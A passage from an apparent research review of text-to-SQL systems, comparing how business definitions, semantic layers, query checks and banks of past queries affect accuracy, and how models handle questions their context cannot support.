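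A note can fairly overlap with the gold query. A precise definition of net revenue has to name `amt_gr`, `rfnd` and the status 'completed', and so does any correct query. But a company writes its definition once, for every question about revenue, and a search then has to find it among many others. BIRD's annotators recorded each note for one question, alongside its query, so the system is given the right fact without having to search for it. The gain on BIRD is therefore best read as an upper limit, reached when the knowledge is correct and retrieval never fails. Nan and colleagues also describe it as a practical upper bound.

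Users who need help with a database can't be expected to write notes on its data. Yet Nan and colleagues found published results for questions without such notes for only five of the 52 methods on BIRD's leaderboard.

### Notes written by software

All three studies built systems that write the notes automatically.

- SEED picks out words in the question that may be stored values and runs small queries to find them. For "Fremont", it checks whether the database lists a county, a district or a city of that name. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 then writes the note, using BIRD's own notes as examples.
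- DIVER splits the question into clauses and investigates each for up to five rounds. GPT-4o can check whether a value exists, list a column's values or read its description. This is how it connects "state special school" with the stored code 'SSS', which a search for similar text would probably miss.
- Companion Agents does most of its work before any question arrives. It samples 200 rows per column and stores typical values, synonyms and a short description. When a question comes in, it selects the relevant entries.

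The table compares generated notes with BIRD's own. The SEED figures are for the version that uses GPT-4o.

| System and model | Source of notes | Gain in points | Share of the gain from BIRD's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS, GPT-4o-mini | SEED | 1.6 | 19% |
| RSL-SQL, GPT-4o | SEED | 3.8 | 34% |
| CodeS-15B | SEED | 12.4 | 113% |
| DAIL-SQL, GPT-4 | SEED | 16.2 | 78% |
| CHESS, qwen-plus | Companion Agents | 4.4 | 30% |
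| RSL-SQL, qwen-plus | Companion Agents | 4.5 | 35% |
| DAIL-SQL, qwen-plus | Companion Agents | 14.1 | 77% |

The two studies agree closely. Generated notes recovered about three-quarters of the benefit for DAIL-SQL, but only a third or less for the more accurate systems, CHESS and RSL-SQL. Those systems may already find much of what a program can discover in a database.

DIVER's gains follow a similar pattern. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 43.0% for plain GPT-4o, but only from 47.9% to 50.9% for CodeS-15B. On the original Spider benchmark, which leaves out questions that need outside knowledge, DIVER's longer notes lowered DAIL-SQL's accuracy from 83.3% to 80.8%. On Spider-DK, a variant that requires such knowledge, they raised it from 69.7% to 71.6%.

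The wording of a note also matters. With an alternative version of SEED that added hints about joins, CHESS did slightly worse than with no notes. Without the hints, CHESS improved by 1.4 points and CodeS got worse by 1.3. Yun and Lee think the prompts in CHESS are tuned to the format of BIRD's notes.

They also argue that, formulas aside, most of the knowledge in BIRD's notes is already in the database and its documentation. That is true of BIRD, but partly because BIRD includes a file describing each column, which is where the meaning of 'POPLATEK TYDNE' comes from. Many company databases have nothing similar, and a program that sees only the codes may not be able to interpret them. Chen and colleagues give an example from a database of Californian schools, where the column `DOC` contains 54 for unified school districts and 52 for elementary ones. Their system identified the two types to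 count but did not supply their codes, so the model could not write the condition.

For the Bavarian question, a program of this kind would probably find 'BY' and might detect that some orders are cancelled. But it would have no reliable way to work out the rule on refunds without access to past queries that apply it.

### Long documents

Some knowledge doesn't fit in a one-line note. In Spider 2.0, 82 of the 632 tasks require an outside document, such as a description of how to classify customers. Lei and colleagues report a success rate of 11.54% on these tasks, compared with 26.64% on tasks that need neither a document nor work inside a data-transformation project.

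The two groups contain different tasks, and those with documents may be harder, so the lower accuracy on them doesn't mean that the documents caused it. When the models made errors, they had usually chosen a sensible approach and explored the database well, but failed to turn the detailed requirements in the supplied document into SQL. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

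Technical documentation helped even less. The researchers gave DAIL-SQL the manual entries for exactly the SQL functions each task needed. With GPT-4o, its accuracy rose from 5.68% to 5.85%, or one extra task out of 547. With o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the reported figure fell from 12.60% to 9.51%, although the researchers' discussion describes a slight improvement. The documentation adds little because models have already learned how SQL functions work.

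### Semantic layers and knowledge graphs

Dave and colleagues describe a semantic layer as a formal mapping between business concepts and the physical schema, which also limits the joins and filters that a query may use. For the invented company, part of it might look like this:

```yaml
net_revenue:
  formula: sum of ord.amt_gr, less refunds added up per order
  required_filter: ord.sts = 'completed'
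  date: ord.ord_dt
  group_by: [region, customer, month]
region:
  column: cust.rgn_cd
  values: {Bavaria: BY, Hamburg: HH}
```

A system can put these definitions in the prompt as text for the model to use when it writes SQL. Alternatively, the model can choose just the metric `net_revenue`, the region BY and the dates, and a program uses the definitions to build the query. This way, the model can't leave out the refunds or count an order twice, but it can still choose the wrong metric.

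A knowledge graph represents this knowledge as a network, with links such as "a customer places an order" and "an order has refunds". An ontology defines which types of things and links may appear in it. The model writes its query in terms of customers and orders, usually in a language called SPARQL, and software connects these concepts to the tables.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev summarise a 2023 test by Juan Sequeda and colleagues at data.world, a data-catalogue company. GPT-4 answered 16.7% of questions about an insurance database correctly in SQL and 54.2% through a knowledge graph. When the researchers later checked each query against the ontology, accuracy rose to about 72%. After that, they saw no invented types or links, only wrong paths between real ones.

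For recent models, most of the evidence comes from companies that sell semantic layers. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for one of them, ran their retail test both with the schema alone and with a document of definitions added to the prompt. The document had about 2,200 tokens and specified, for example, which table to use for "sales".

| Model | Schema only | Schema and definitions | Answers corrected | Answers made wrong |
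|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The gains of 17 to 23 points are about as large as GPT-4's gain from BIRD's notes three years earlier, so definitions still help better models, at least on this database. With the document, each model also got a few questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it, though some of those changes may be due to chance.

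An analyst who knew the dataset wrote the document without seeing the final wording of the questions. An organisation's own documentation might fit its users' questions less well. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong, often because the question needed a calculation that the document did not define, such as a percentile or a correlation.

Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, tested the other approach, in which a program called a semantic layer builds the query. They work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. They put 11 questions about an insurance database to two models, 20 times each. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, three of the questions need joins that the layer cannot express without further work.

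| Questions | SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Layer, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that the layer covered | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Three that it did not cover | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| All 11, with three added tables | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

For the last row, a language model created three new tables that combine existing ones and extended the layer to cover them. The tables raised the accuracy of ordinary SQL by 25.5 points for Sonnet and 19.6 for Codex, more than the 8.2 and 15.9 points by which the layer then beat SQL. Much of the benefit in this test therefore came from tidier tables, which help either approach.

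Repeating a question 20 times measures how consistent a model is, but the test still covers only 11 questions. The model also designed the three tables to answer exactly those questions. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that a system from Bodo, a rival company, answered 220 out of 220 correctly on the same set. The system analyses the schema automatically instead of using hand-written definitions. dbt Labs had already published the questions, so this result doesn't show how the system would do on new ones.

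### Supplying definitions and enforcing them

Pillai (2026) argues in *GROUND* that definitions in a prompt are not enough, because a model can ignore them. The GROUND system also checks each query before it runs. It checks the names, the metric's formula, the joins, the required filters, the level at which the query aggregates data, the likely cost and the rows that the user may see. If a check fails, the model gets a list of the problems and can revise the query up to three times.

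Pillai, a data architect at the car-services company Cox Automotive, wrote 100 questions for an invented car-dealer database. In 82 of them, the right response is a query. Four systems answered them, all using Claude Opus 4.8:

- Schema only: the prompt contains the full schema.
- Schema-RAG: a keyword search retrieves descriptions of tables and columns.
- Definitions only: the prompt contains the approved metrics and the ways to group them.
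- GROUND: the prompt contains the whole semantic layer and the user's access rule, and the system checks the query.

| | Schema only | Schema-RAG | Definitions only | GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that ran | 95.1% | 64.6% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Correct values | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| Required filter missing | 78% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Access rule broken | 78% | 53% | 35% | 0% |
| Tokens per question | 2,140 | 1,574 | 6,102 | 10,714 |

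None of the four systems referred to a table or column that did not exist. The first two still got every answer wrong, because service revenue at this company includes only closed repair orders from retail customers at active dealers, and their prompts did not include that rule. Schema-RAG also wrote faulty queries or rejected questions it could have answered, because its search often missed the relevant tables.

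Approved definitions solved the problem of missing filters. Pillai bases an argument about enforcement on the remaining gap between 50% and 95%, but the comparison doesn't isolate enforcement. Only GROUND was told which dealers each user may see. Without that rule, a model can't know that a total for the whole country is wrong for a manager who should see only the western region. GROUND's prompt also had extra information on joins and dates.

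The checks led to a revision for only 9 of the 82 questions, so the model usually complied once the rules were in its prompt. Pillai did not run the fairer test of giving one system the access rules without the checks. GROUND had no violations partly because Pillai scored the systems with the same checks that GROUND uses to correct its queries.

A second test avoids some of these problems. It uses 271,718 real complaints about vehicle safety from US government data and 40 questions with hand-written gold queries. GROUND answered all of them correctly, compared with 68% for definitions only and 65% for schema only. In repeated runs with four models, no query broke an access rule or left out a required filter. Accuracy still depended on the model, ranging from 97% for Claude Opus 4.8 to about 75% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model.

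Even nine revisions in 82 questions are a good reason to enforce access rules, since one failure can expose confidential data. This doesn't require a semantic layer, because many database products can restrict the rows each user sees, whatever query the model writes. The meaning of "net revenue" is harder to enforce. A program can check that a query contains the approved formula, but the model must first recognise that the question is about net revenue.

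### Upkeep and coverage

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIRD-History* that writing definitions and keeping them current takes considerable work by experts, particularly as schemas and business rules change. None of these studies measured how many hours it takes. If the invented company began to count partly delivered orders as revenue, the answers would all agree with one another but follow the old rule until someone changed the definition.

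Longer prompts cost less than the labour of writing the definitions. GROUND used five times as many tokens as the schema-only system and took 1.3 times as long. Its semantic layer is the same for every question, so a model provider can store the processed text and charge less for reusing it. But the layer has only ten metrics. An organisation with thousands would have to search for the relevant definitions, and that search could fail just as a search for tables can.

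No layer covers every question. If the manager asks how long Bavarian customers wait for a refund, and nobody has defined that metric, a program that builds queries only from approved definitions can't answer. In Ganz and Perigaud's test, the layer returned an error message for such questions. Direct SQL answered most of them correctly, but its wrong answers were usually plausible figures. Ganz and Perigaud recommend the layer for figures that go to boards or auditors, and direct SQL for exploratory questions that the layer doesn't cover.

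## When do past queries help as examples, and when do they mislead?

Past queries help most when a new question repeats much of their logic. In a test from November 2026, three stored queries raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on reworded questions, but by no more than 3 points once three-quarters of the logic was new. Past queries can mislead when they follow a different convention from the one the user expects, even if each correctly answers its own question.

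### What a past query adds to the schema

Suppose an analyst has already answered "What was Hamburg's net revenue in the second quarter?" and stored the question with its SQL. For the Bavarian question, the model has to change only the region and the dates. The stored query also contains the rule on refunds, even if nobody has written down a definition of net revenue.

Zhou and colleagues divide the knowledge in past queries into five kinds. The last column shows where the Hamburg query contains each kind.

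| Kind | Part of the SQL | In the Hamburg query |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | `SELECT` | Gross amount less refunds |
| Condition | `WHERE` | Only completed orders |
| Relation | `JOIN` | Orders to customers through `cust_id` |
| Dimension | `GROUP BY` | Refunds added up for each order |
| Output | `ORDER BY`, `LIMIT`, `DISTINCT` | None, because the result is a single total |

In one example, a question about a club member's home town requires a join from `member.zip` to `zip_code.zip_code`. The researchers consider this link hard to infer from the names, but the model copied it from a past query. Joins from past queries are most useful in databases that do not declare their keys. The system in *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) works without schema documentation, using query logs to build a network of table relationships and business terms.

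Examples affect the correctness of queries more than their validity. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) reports on a company system in a reduced version without example queries. Every query this version wrote used real tables and columns, and 98% compiled, but only 24% of the answers scored 4 or more. The reduced version may have lacked other context too, so the missing examples may not explain all the low scores.

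### How a system chooses examples

The best-known method is DAIL-SQL, which Gao, Wang and colleagues developed at Alibaba (*Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models*, 2023). It chooses examples in four steps.

1. It hides the table names, column names and values in every question, so that "How many authors are there?" and "How many farms are there?" look the same.
2. A model writes a draft query for the new question.
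3. The system ranks the stored questions by their similarity to the new one and keeps those whose SQL has a similar structure to the draft.
4. The prompt shows each chosen question with its SQL but without its schema, which leaves room for more examples.

Gao and colleagues compared ways of choosing five examples for GPT-4 on Spider. The last column shows how often GPT-4's query had the same clauses as the gold query.

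| Examples | Execution accuracy | Same clauses as the gold query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 22.1% |
| Random | 79.5% | 51.6% |
| Similar questions | 79.9% | 58.2% |
| Similar questions, with names hidden | 82.0% | 66.8% |
| Similar questions and similar SQL | 82.4% | 71.9% |

Random examples account for about 7 of the 10 points gained. All the examples came from other databases, so they could not contain the right join path or business rule. The last column suggests that GPT-4 was learning the benchmark's SQL style. *Text2SQL-Flow* (2025) reports a similar pattern on BIRD, with 52.5% accuracy with no examples, 56.6% with random ones and 58.8% with DAIL-SQL's selection.

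An organisation's past queries can supply missing business knowledge, but using a draft query to choose among them may lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 1,393 questions that require knowledge from past queries on the same database. DAIL-SQL was 40.8% accurate when it chose examples by question alone and 38.8% when it also compared their SQL structure with that of a draft. The draft lacked the knowledge that the examples were supposed to provide, so the comparison removed some of the right examples.

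The paper's retriever splits past queries into the five kinds of component, describes each component in words, and searches those descriptions. It found 83.1% of the necessary knowledge, compared with 48.8% when searching by question similarity. It raised DAIL-SQL's accuracy to 51.3%, but improved OpenSearch-SQL, a stronger system, by only 1.8 points.

Almost two-thirds of what this retriever returned was irrelevant, and the irrelevant material caused errors. For a question about the strongest superheroes, it returned 14 past queries. Some selected every hero with the maximum strength, while others sorted the heroes and kept only the first. The model copied the second pattern and missed the other heroes who tied for first place.

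### Synthetic examples for an industrial database

A new system has no past questions paired with SQL, but a model can write such pairs. In *Improving the Accuracy of Text-to-SQL Tools based on Large Language Models* (2024), Coelho, Nascimento and colleagues did this for an energy company's maintenance database with 27 tables and 585 columns. The company is probably Petrobras, which employs one of the researchers and helped fund the work.

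Their program creates each pair as follows.

1. It picks one or more columns at random, favouring those that users are likely to ask about. For example, it might pick `Classification` in the table of maintenance plans.
2. GPT-3.5 looks at sample values and writes a question in the database's own terms, asking for all plans with `Classification` equal to 1.
3. GPT-4 translates this question into SQL, which is easy because the question already contains the right names.
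4. GPT-3.5 consults the documentation, finds that users call these "critical plans", and rewrites the question as "List all critical plans".

The program produced 24,861 pairs that use one column each and 46,215 that combine several. For each of 100 test questions, the system retrieved the pairs with the most similar wording. The table shows GPT-4's results. The "views" are versions of the database tables with readable names and some ready-made joins.

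| Context in the prompt | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 15 pairs, no schema | 42 |
| Views | 74 |
| Views and 8 single-column pairs | 79 |

Without a schema, the model answered 26 of the 33 simple questions correctly but only 16 of the other 67. It sometimes invented tables and columns, or used irrelevant tables from the examples. Examples do not replace the schema, because they cover only the parts of the database that earlier questions used.

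When the prompt also included the views, adding the pairs produced five more correct answers out of 100. That is a small difference, although accuracy on complex questions rose from 56% to 68%. On Mondial, a public geographic database, the researchers found that several similar examples confused the model on simple questions.

Synthetic pairs can turn documentation into usable examples, but like the software-generated notes for BIRD, they can't supply a business rule that nobody has recorded.

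### When two correct entries disagree

Organisations that collect vetted queries usually check them one at a time. In *Know Your Context Bank*, Li, Pourreza and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that this misses "context bank rot", a problem that appears only when entries are compared.

Counting is the most common source of conflicting examples in the tests. Suppose someone asks how many customers placed an order in the third quarter. In the sample data, `COUNT(cust_id)` on the orders returns 4, but `COUNT(DISTINCT cust_id)` returns 3 because Lang & Sohn ordered twice. If the bank of past queries contains both versions, the model has conflicting examples of how to count customers.

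The researchers' main example comes from BIRD's financial database. In one entry, the question is which accounts in Tabor are "eligible for loans," and the query selects accounts whose user is registered as the owner. In another, the question is how many accounts in Prague are eligible, and the query selects accounts with a record in the loan table. Both queries run and pass individual review, but they define eligibility differently. The second definition seems weaker because it leaves out eligible accounts that have never had a loan.

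To find such cases, Li and colleagues break each query into separate decisions, such as a filter, a join or a way of counting. They then compare two entries and put each decision into one of three groups:

- Aligned: both queries make the decision with the same SQL.
- Conflicting: both make it, but with different SQL that the questions do not explain.
- Novel: only one query makes it, or the difference comes from a value that each question names for itself.

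Let *ρ* be the number of distinct decisions in the two queries together. Each decision *r* that both queries make gets a weight between 0 and 1 for alignment and another for conflict. The profile of the pair is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{r} w_{\text{align}}(r), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{r} w_{\text{conf}}(r), \qquad \omega = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

where *α* is the aligned share, *β* the conflicting share and *ω* the novel share.

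| Pair of questions | Aligned | Conflicting | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools in Amador, or in Alameda, with the same range of grades | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Accounts in Tabor, or in Prague, eligible for loans | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The two school queries involve five decisions and differ only in the county, which is given in each question. The two loan queries involve three decisions. The only one that appears in both is how to define eligibility, and their definitions conflict.

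A bank of 1,500 entries can contain over 100,000 pairs of entries that share a database, and comparing them all with a large model would be expensive. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash label a sample, discarded the pairs on which the two disagreed, and trained a smaller model to estimate the profiles. The smaller model flagged a conflict in about 5% of overlapping pairs in BIRD, ranging from 1.0% in one database to 22.2% in the financial one.

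Most flagged pairs are not real contradictions. In BIRD's database of Californian schools, the researchers examined 252 pairs with at least a slight conflict score and found only four in which both questions were the same request. Deleting every flagged entry would therefore discard many good queries. When the researchers tried a simple version of this, the remaining entries were no better as training data than a control set.

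### Cleaning a bank

In Li and colleagues' cleaning method, two models first check every entry against its question and the result of its SQL. A model then reviews the pairs that may conflict, using a rulebook of ten conventions. One rule is to prefer `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)` when a join could count the same customer twice. Another is to prefer a single row when a question asks for "the highest", unless it asks for ties. An organisation can change these rules, and might want to, because the rule on ties could lead the model to favour the query that gave the wrong answer about superheroes in Zhou and colleagues' test.

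The method removed 1,332 of the 6,980 entries in BIRD's training set. Most were plain errors rather than disagreements, since 1,252 failed the first check. The removals look accurate, because an independent expert audit had reviewed some of the removed entries and corrected the SQL in 92.4% of those it reviewed.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the cleaned set and on a random set of the same size. Accuracy was 2.6 points higher with the cleaned set, averaged over four rounds of training. This shows that removing bad entries helps, but it gives little evidence about consistency, because the cleaning mostly removed errors. They also did only one training run on each set, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

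### Testing the effect of conventions

To isolate consistency, the researchers took 84 pairs of BIRD entries in which their models had judged both queries defensible. The queries disagreed about counting in 53 pairs and about ties in 16. The researchers gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 120 questions from these pairs. Each prompt included about 17 examples from other pairs, one per database.

In the "matching" condition, the examples followed the same convention as the question's gold query. In the "opposite" condition they followed the other convention, and in the "mixed" condition they were split about evenly between the two. A second test used 151 counting questions that did not belong to any pair.

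| Examples in the prompt | 120 paired questions | 151 outside questions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching convention | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| Mixed | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| None | 58.3% | 66.2% |
| Opposite convention | 53.3% | 40.4% |

Matching examples led to 16 more correct answers than opposite ones on the paired questions and 45 more on the outside questions, even though the examples for the outside questions came from other databases and did not resemble the questions. The model was copying a habit from the examples rather than finding the answer in a similar query.

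On the outside questions, matching examples added 6 correct answers to the model's score without examples, while opposite ones removed 39. The model probably guessed the expected convention most of the time, so matching examples had little left to correct. Mixed examples gave slightly worse results than no examples.

The researchers chose the examples in the matching condition by looking at the gold query, which a real system wouldn't have. This condition represents an organisation whose users all expect the convention in its example bank. The test also depends on the models' judgement that both queries in a pair are defensible. On the plain meaning of "how many customers", counting Lang & Sohn twice is wrong. If some pairs contain such mistakes, the test partly measures how easily examples spread an error, which matters just as much to anyone who maintains a bank.

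Consistency among the examples matters less when the question is clear. The researchers repeated the test on 470 BIRD questions grouped by the form of their SQL, without using a model as judge. Consistent examples beat mixed ones by 12.1 points when the question's wording left the convention open, but by only 0.8 points when the wording specified it, for instance by asking for "distinct" customers or a "percentage".

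*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a related effect outside databases. In tests on sentiment, logic and math word problems, changing the examples' inputs could substantially reduce accuracy, even though every example was still correct.

### How much disagreement a bank can tolerate

Li and colleagues also built an artificial bank to control the share of conflicting entries. They started with 75 entries that followed the test questions' conventions on counting and ties, then added up to 75 that followed the opposite conventions. For each of 246 real questions from BIRD and Spider, the system retrieved the eight most similar entries.

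| Conflicting entries in the bank | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 70.7% |
| 19% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| 33% | 65.0% | 61.8% |
| 43% | 59.3% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| No bank | 57.3% | 49.2% |

With 19% of the entries in conflict, Gemini lost more than a third of the benefit of the bank, and Claude lost about a fifth. With half in conflict, Gemini lost almost all of it. The useful entries were still in the bank, but they competed with the conflicting ones for the eight places in the prompt.

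Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the artificial entries, which could have affected its own results, but Gemini's accuracy fell in the same way. The decline was steepest for counting. The test deliberately uses questions whose answers depend on these conventions, so accuracy would probably fall less on an ordinary mix of questions.

### How far the benefit reaches

A model could score well with a bank just by copying stored answers. To test how far the benefit extends beyond copying, Li and colleagues used the aligned share *α* to measure distance. They had models rewrite the questions in a cleaned bank of 1,501 BIRD entries so that a chosen part of the logic was new. They kept a question only if the scorer confirmed its distance and two models both judged its gold query correct.

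For each question, the system retrieved the three entries that shared the most words with it. The last group of questions came from databases that the bank did not cover.

| New logic in the question | Questions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, no bank | With bank | Gain | Claude Sonnet 5, no bank | With bank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only reworded | 397 | 76.8% | 99.0% | +22.2 | 75.8% | 96.7% | +20.9 |
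| About a quarter | 200 | 78.0% | 90.0% | +12.0 | 76.5% | 90.0% | +13.5 |
| About half | 200 | 76.5% | 87.0% | +10.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | +7.5 |
| About three-quarters | 100 | 76.0% | 79.0% | +3.0 | 78.0% | 77.0% | −1.0 |
| Different database | 200 | 74.0% | 77.0% | +3.0 | 71.0% | 76.0% | +5.0 |

Accuracy without the bank is nearly constant because the researchers selected questions of similar difficulty. This makes the gains easier to compare, but in practice questions further from the bank may also be harder. The two models tested also generated the questions, so the wording may suit them. With only 100 questions at three-quarters, the gains of 3 and −1 points can't be distinguished from zero or from each other. A second version based on Spider showed the same general decline.

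The last row suggests that irrelevant examples do no harm, but in the convention test, examples from other databases greatly reduced accuracy. The difference is probably due to the conventions the examples follow. The example bank in the distance test was clean and followed BIRD's usual style, whereas the researchers chose the harmful examples in the convention test to contradict the gold queries. An example about an unrelated subject is safe only if its conventions don't conflict with those the answer should follow.

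Some of the decline could come from the search, since word matching may miss the right entry for a heavily changed question. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of another cause in *MEM-SQL*. They built 1,600 questions from 823 verified queries and tested six models, all given the schema. Retrieving examples in the style of DAIL-SQL raised accuracy from 45.1% to 55.4% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 36.1% to 42.9% for GPT-6 Luna, so the method still helps current models.

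Their own system stores whole queries as templates, along with reusable parts and links between business terms and columns. Its accuracy, averaged over the six models, depended heavily on what a new question had in common with the past ones.

| What the new question reuses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same query, with the question reworded | 88.2% |
| The same query with different values | 77.7% |
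| Business concepts, in new logic | 68.2% |
| A calculation with different values, in other logic | 39.7% |
| A join path, with different filters or grouping | 31.3% |
| A calculation, inside a new query structure | 14.8% |

These groups may differ in difficulty even without any history, so the table does not measure the benefit of past queries. But it does show that the model can fail to combine past queries even when the search finds the right ones. For questions that placed calculations from several past queries in a new structure, the system retrieved all the right queries about 91% of the time, yet only about 10% of the answers were correct.

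Wang and colleagues also found that good examples can make the full schema unnecessary for many questions. When they changed DAIL-SQL to consult the schema only if the examples seemed insufficient, accuracy rose for all six models, and prompts were at least 60% shorter on average. Leaving out the schema carries the risk that Coelho and colleagues encountered. In the MEM-SQL system, which also omits it when possible, 10.8% of wrong answers were queries that failed to run, compared with 3.2% for a system that always consulted the schema.

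### Training on the bank instead

An organisation can also train a model on its bank of past queries instead of retrieving examples for each question. Li and colleagues tested this by training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 12B, for 20 passes over the 1,501 entries. The test prompts contained the schema and the question but no examples.

The baseline for Qwen is a copy that had the same amount of training on other databases, which separates knowledge of the bank from general practice at writing SQL. The baseline for Gemma is the original model.

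| New logic in the question | Qwen, other training | Qwen, bank | Gemma, original | Gemma, bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only reworded | 54.4% | 92.4% | 71.8% | 98.0% |
| About a quarter | 39.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| About half | 36.5% | 45.5% | 73.0% | 58.0% |
| About three-quarters | 40.0% | 41.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| Different database | 46.0% | 48.0% | 69.0% | 57.0% |

Qwen's gains shrink as questions differ more from the bank of past queries, much as the gains from retrieval do. Gemma memorised the bank almost perfectly but got worse at less similar questions, losing 15 points when half the logic was new and 12 points on other databases. Early in this training, more than a third of its queries briefly failed to run, mostly because they used invented or unquoted column names, even though the schema was in the prompt.

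The damage depends on how intensive the training is. After a less intensive run of eight rounds, Gemma's score on other databases did not fall, but its score on reworded questions reached only 86.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little. Retrieval is also easier to maintain, because deleting a bad entry removes it from all future prompts.

### A consistent bank can be consistently wrong

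If every stored query for net revenue ignored refunds, the entries would agree perfectly and the model would return 900 euros for Bavaria each time. Comparing the entries with one another could not reveal the mistake. Li and colleagues combine conflicts and duplicates into a "Bank Health Index":

$$\text{BHI} = 100\,(1-c)^2(1-d)$$

Here *c* is the share of overlapping pairs with a flagged conflict, and *d* is the share in which one entry largely repeats the other. In the convention test, the index gave the matching and opposite examples the same score, even though the opposite examples reduced accuracy on outside questions to 40.4%. The researchers recommend treating a bank's conventions as policies that people can inspect and challenge.

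A store of correct past queries can go out of date, just as written definitions can. Wang and colleagues kept their store fixed and did not test what happens when a definition changes.

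## What happens when the context lacks what the question needs?

Most models write a query anyway. When researchers gave 16 models flawed database questions without warning them about the flaws, the models declined less than a fifth of the time. Software can catch a query that names a nonexistent column, but it usually misses one that uses real columns to answer a slightly different question.

### One missing table, three outcomes

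Suppose that the search for the Bavarian question finds `cust` and `ord` but misses `rfnd`. The prompt then contains no information about refunds. The model might invent a column for them:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amt_gr - o.refund_amt) AS net_revenue
FROM ord AS o
JOIN cust AS c ON c.cust_id = o.cust_id
WHERE c.rgn_cd = 'BY'
  AND o.sts = 'completed'
  AND o.ord_dt >= '2026-07-01'
  AND o.ord_dt <  '2026-10-01';
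```

The database rejects this query because `ord` has no column called `refund_amt`.

The model might instead use only the columns it has and begin the query with `SELECT SUM(o.amt_gr) AS net_revenue`. The query runs but returns 900 euros, the revenue before refunds, rather than the correct figure of 820.

Or the model might abstain, replying that it cannot calculate net revenue because the schema contains no refunds.

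The second outcome is the hardest to notice. Every name in the query is real, the figure is plausible, and the result is labeled `net_revenue`. Someone who reads the SQL will find the mistake only if they know the company subtracts refunds. *Query Carefully* (2025) describes such output as a hidden risk because users may take it as correct.

Abstaining is safer, but it isn't the best response here, because the database contains the refunds and a second search might find them. The prompt doesn't show whether the search missed a table or the company never had one. If the prompt includes the definition of net revenue, the model can at least detect that something is missing.

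### Retrieved text makes models less likely to abstain

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for general-knowledge questions, where the context is retrieved text instead of a schema. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify contexts by this definition, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases.

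The table shows how often three models declined to answer.

| Model | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decline is desirable, because the text often contains the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

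The models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from training data, and others were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions. Models are less likely to succeed in these ways with a private database. They can't have learned the company's refunds from public text, and giving gross revenue as net revenue would be correct only if there were no refunds.

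Abstaining whenever the context was insufficient would have lost these correct answers, so the researchers combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence. The system abstained when the combined score fell below a threshold. With this method, the share of the system's answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. Training models to reply "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

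### Questions the database cannot answer

Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2024) built *PRACTIQ*, a set of four types of questions that a database cannot answer, along with ambiguous ones. They started with questions from Spider and changed the databases, for instance by deleting a column or value that the question needs.

| What is missing | Example |
|---|---|
| A column to return | What was the nickname of an Olympic wrestling champion? |
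| A column to filter by | Which team comes from a town known for tin mining? |
| A stored value | What is the home ground of the New York Yankees? (The table does not list them.) |
| A link between tables | Which student borrowed this book? (No key connects students to the library's tables.) |

Models had to classify each question as answerable or as having one of the eight kinds of problem. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 74.3% of the time, and 77.4% when the prompt also contained exactly the right stored values. The prompt defined every category and gave three examples of each, so the test measures whether a model can find a problem when told to look for one.

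Human experts scored 88.3% on a sample. They often judged questions about missing values answerable because they assumed the value existed and the search had failed to retrieve it. A model that sees only part of a database also has difficulty telling whether a value is missing from the database or just wasn't retrieved.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The study paired each of 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD with a flawed version that was ambiguous, contradicted itself, asked for data that the database lacks, or asked for a forecast. Each of the 16 models answered both versions of every question with three prompts. The first only asked for SQL, the second added that the question might contain errors, and the third stated that the question was flawed, even when it was not.

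The table shows averages over all the models. The abstention score gives half credit for a partial refusal.

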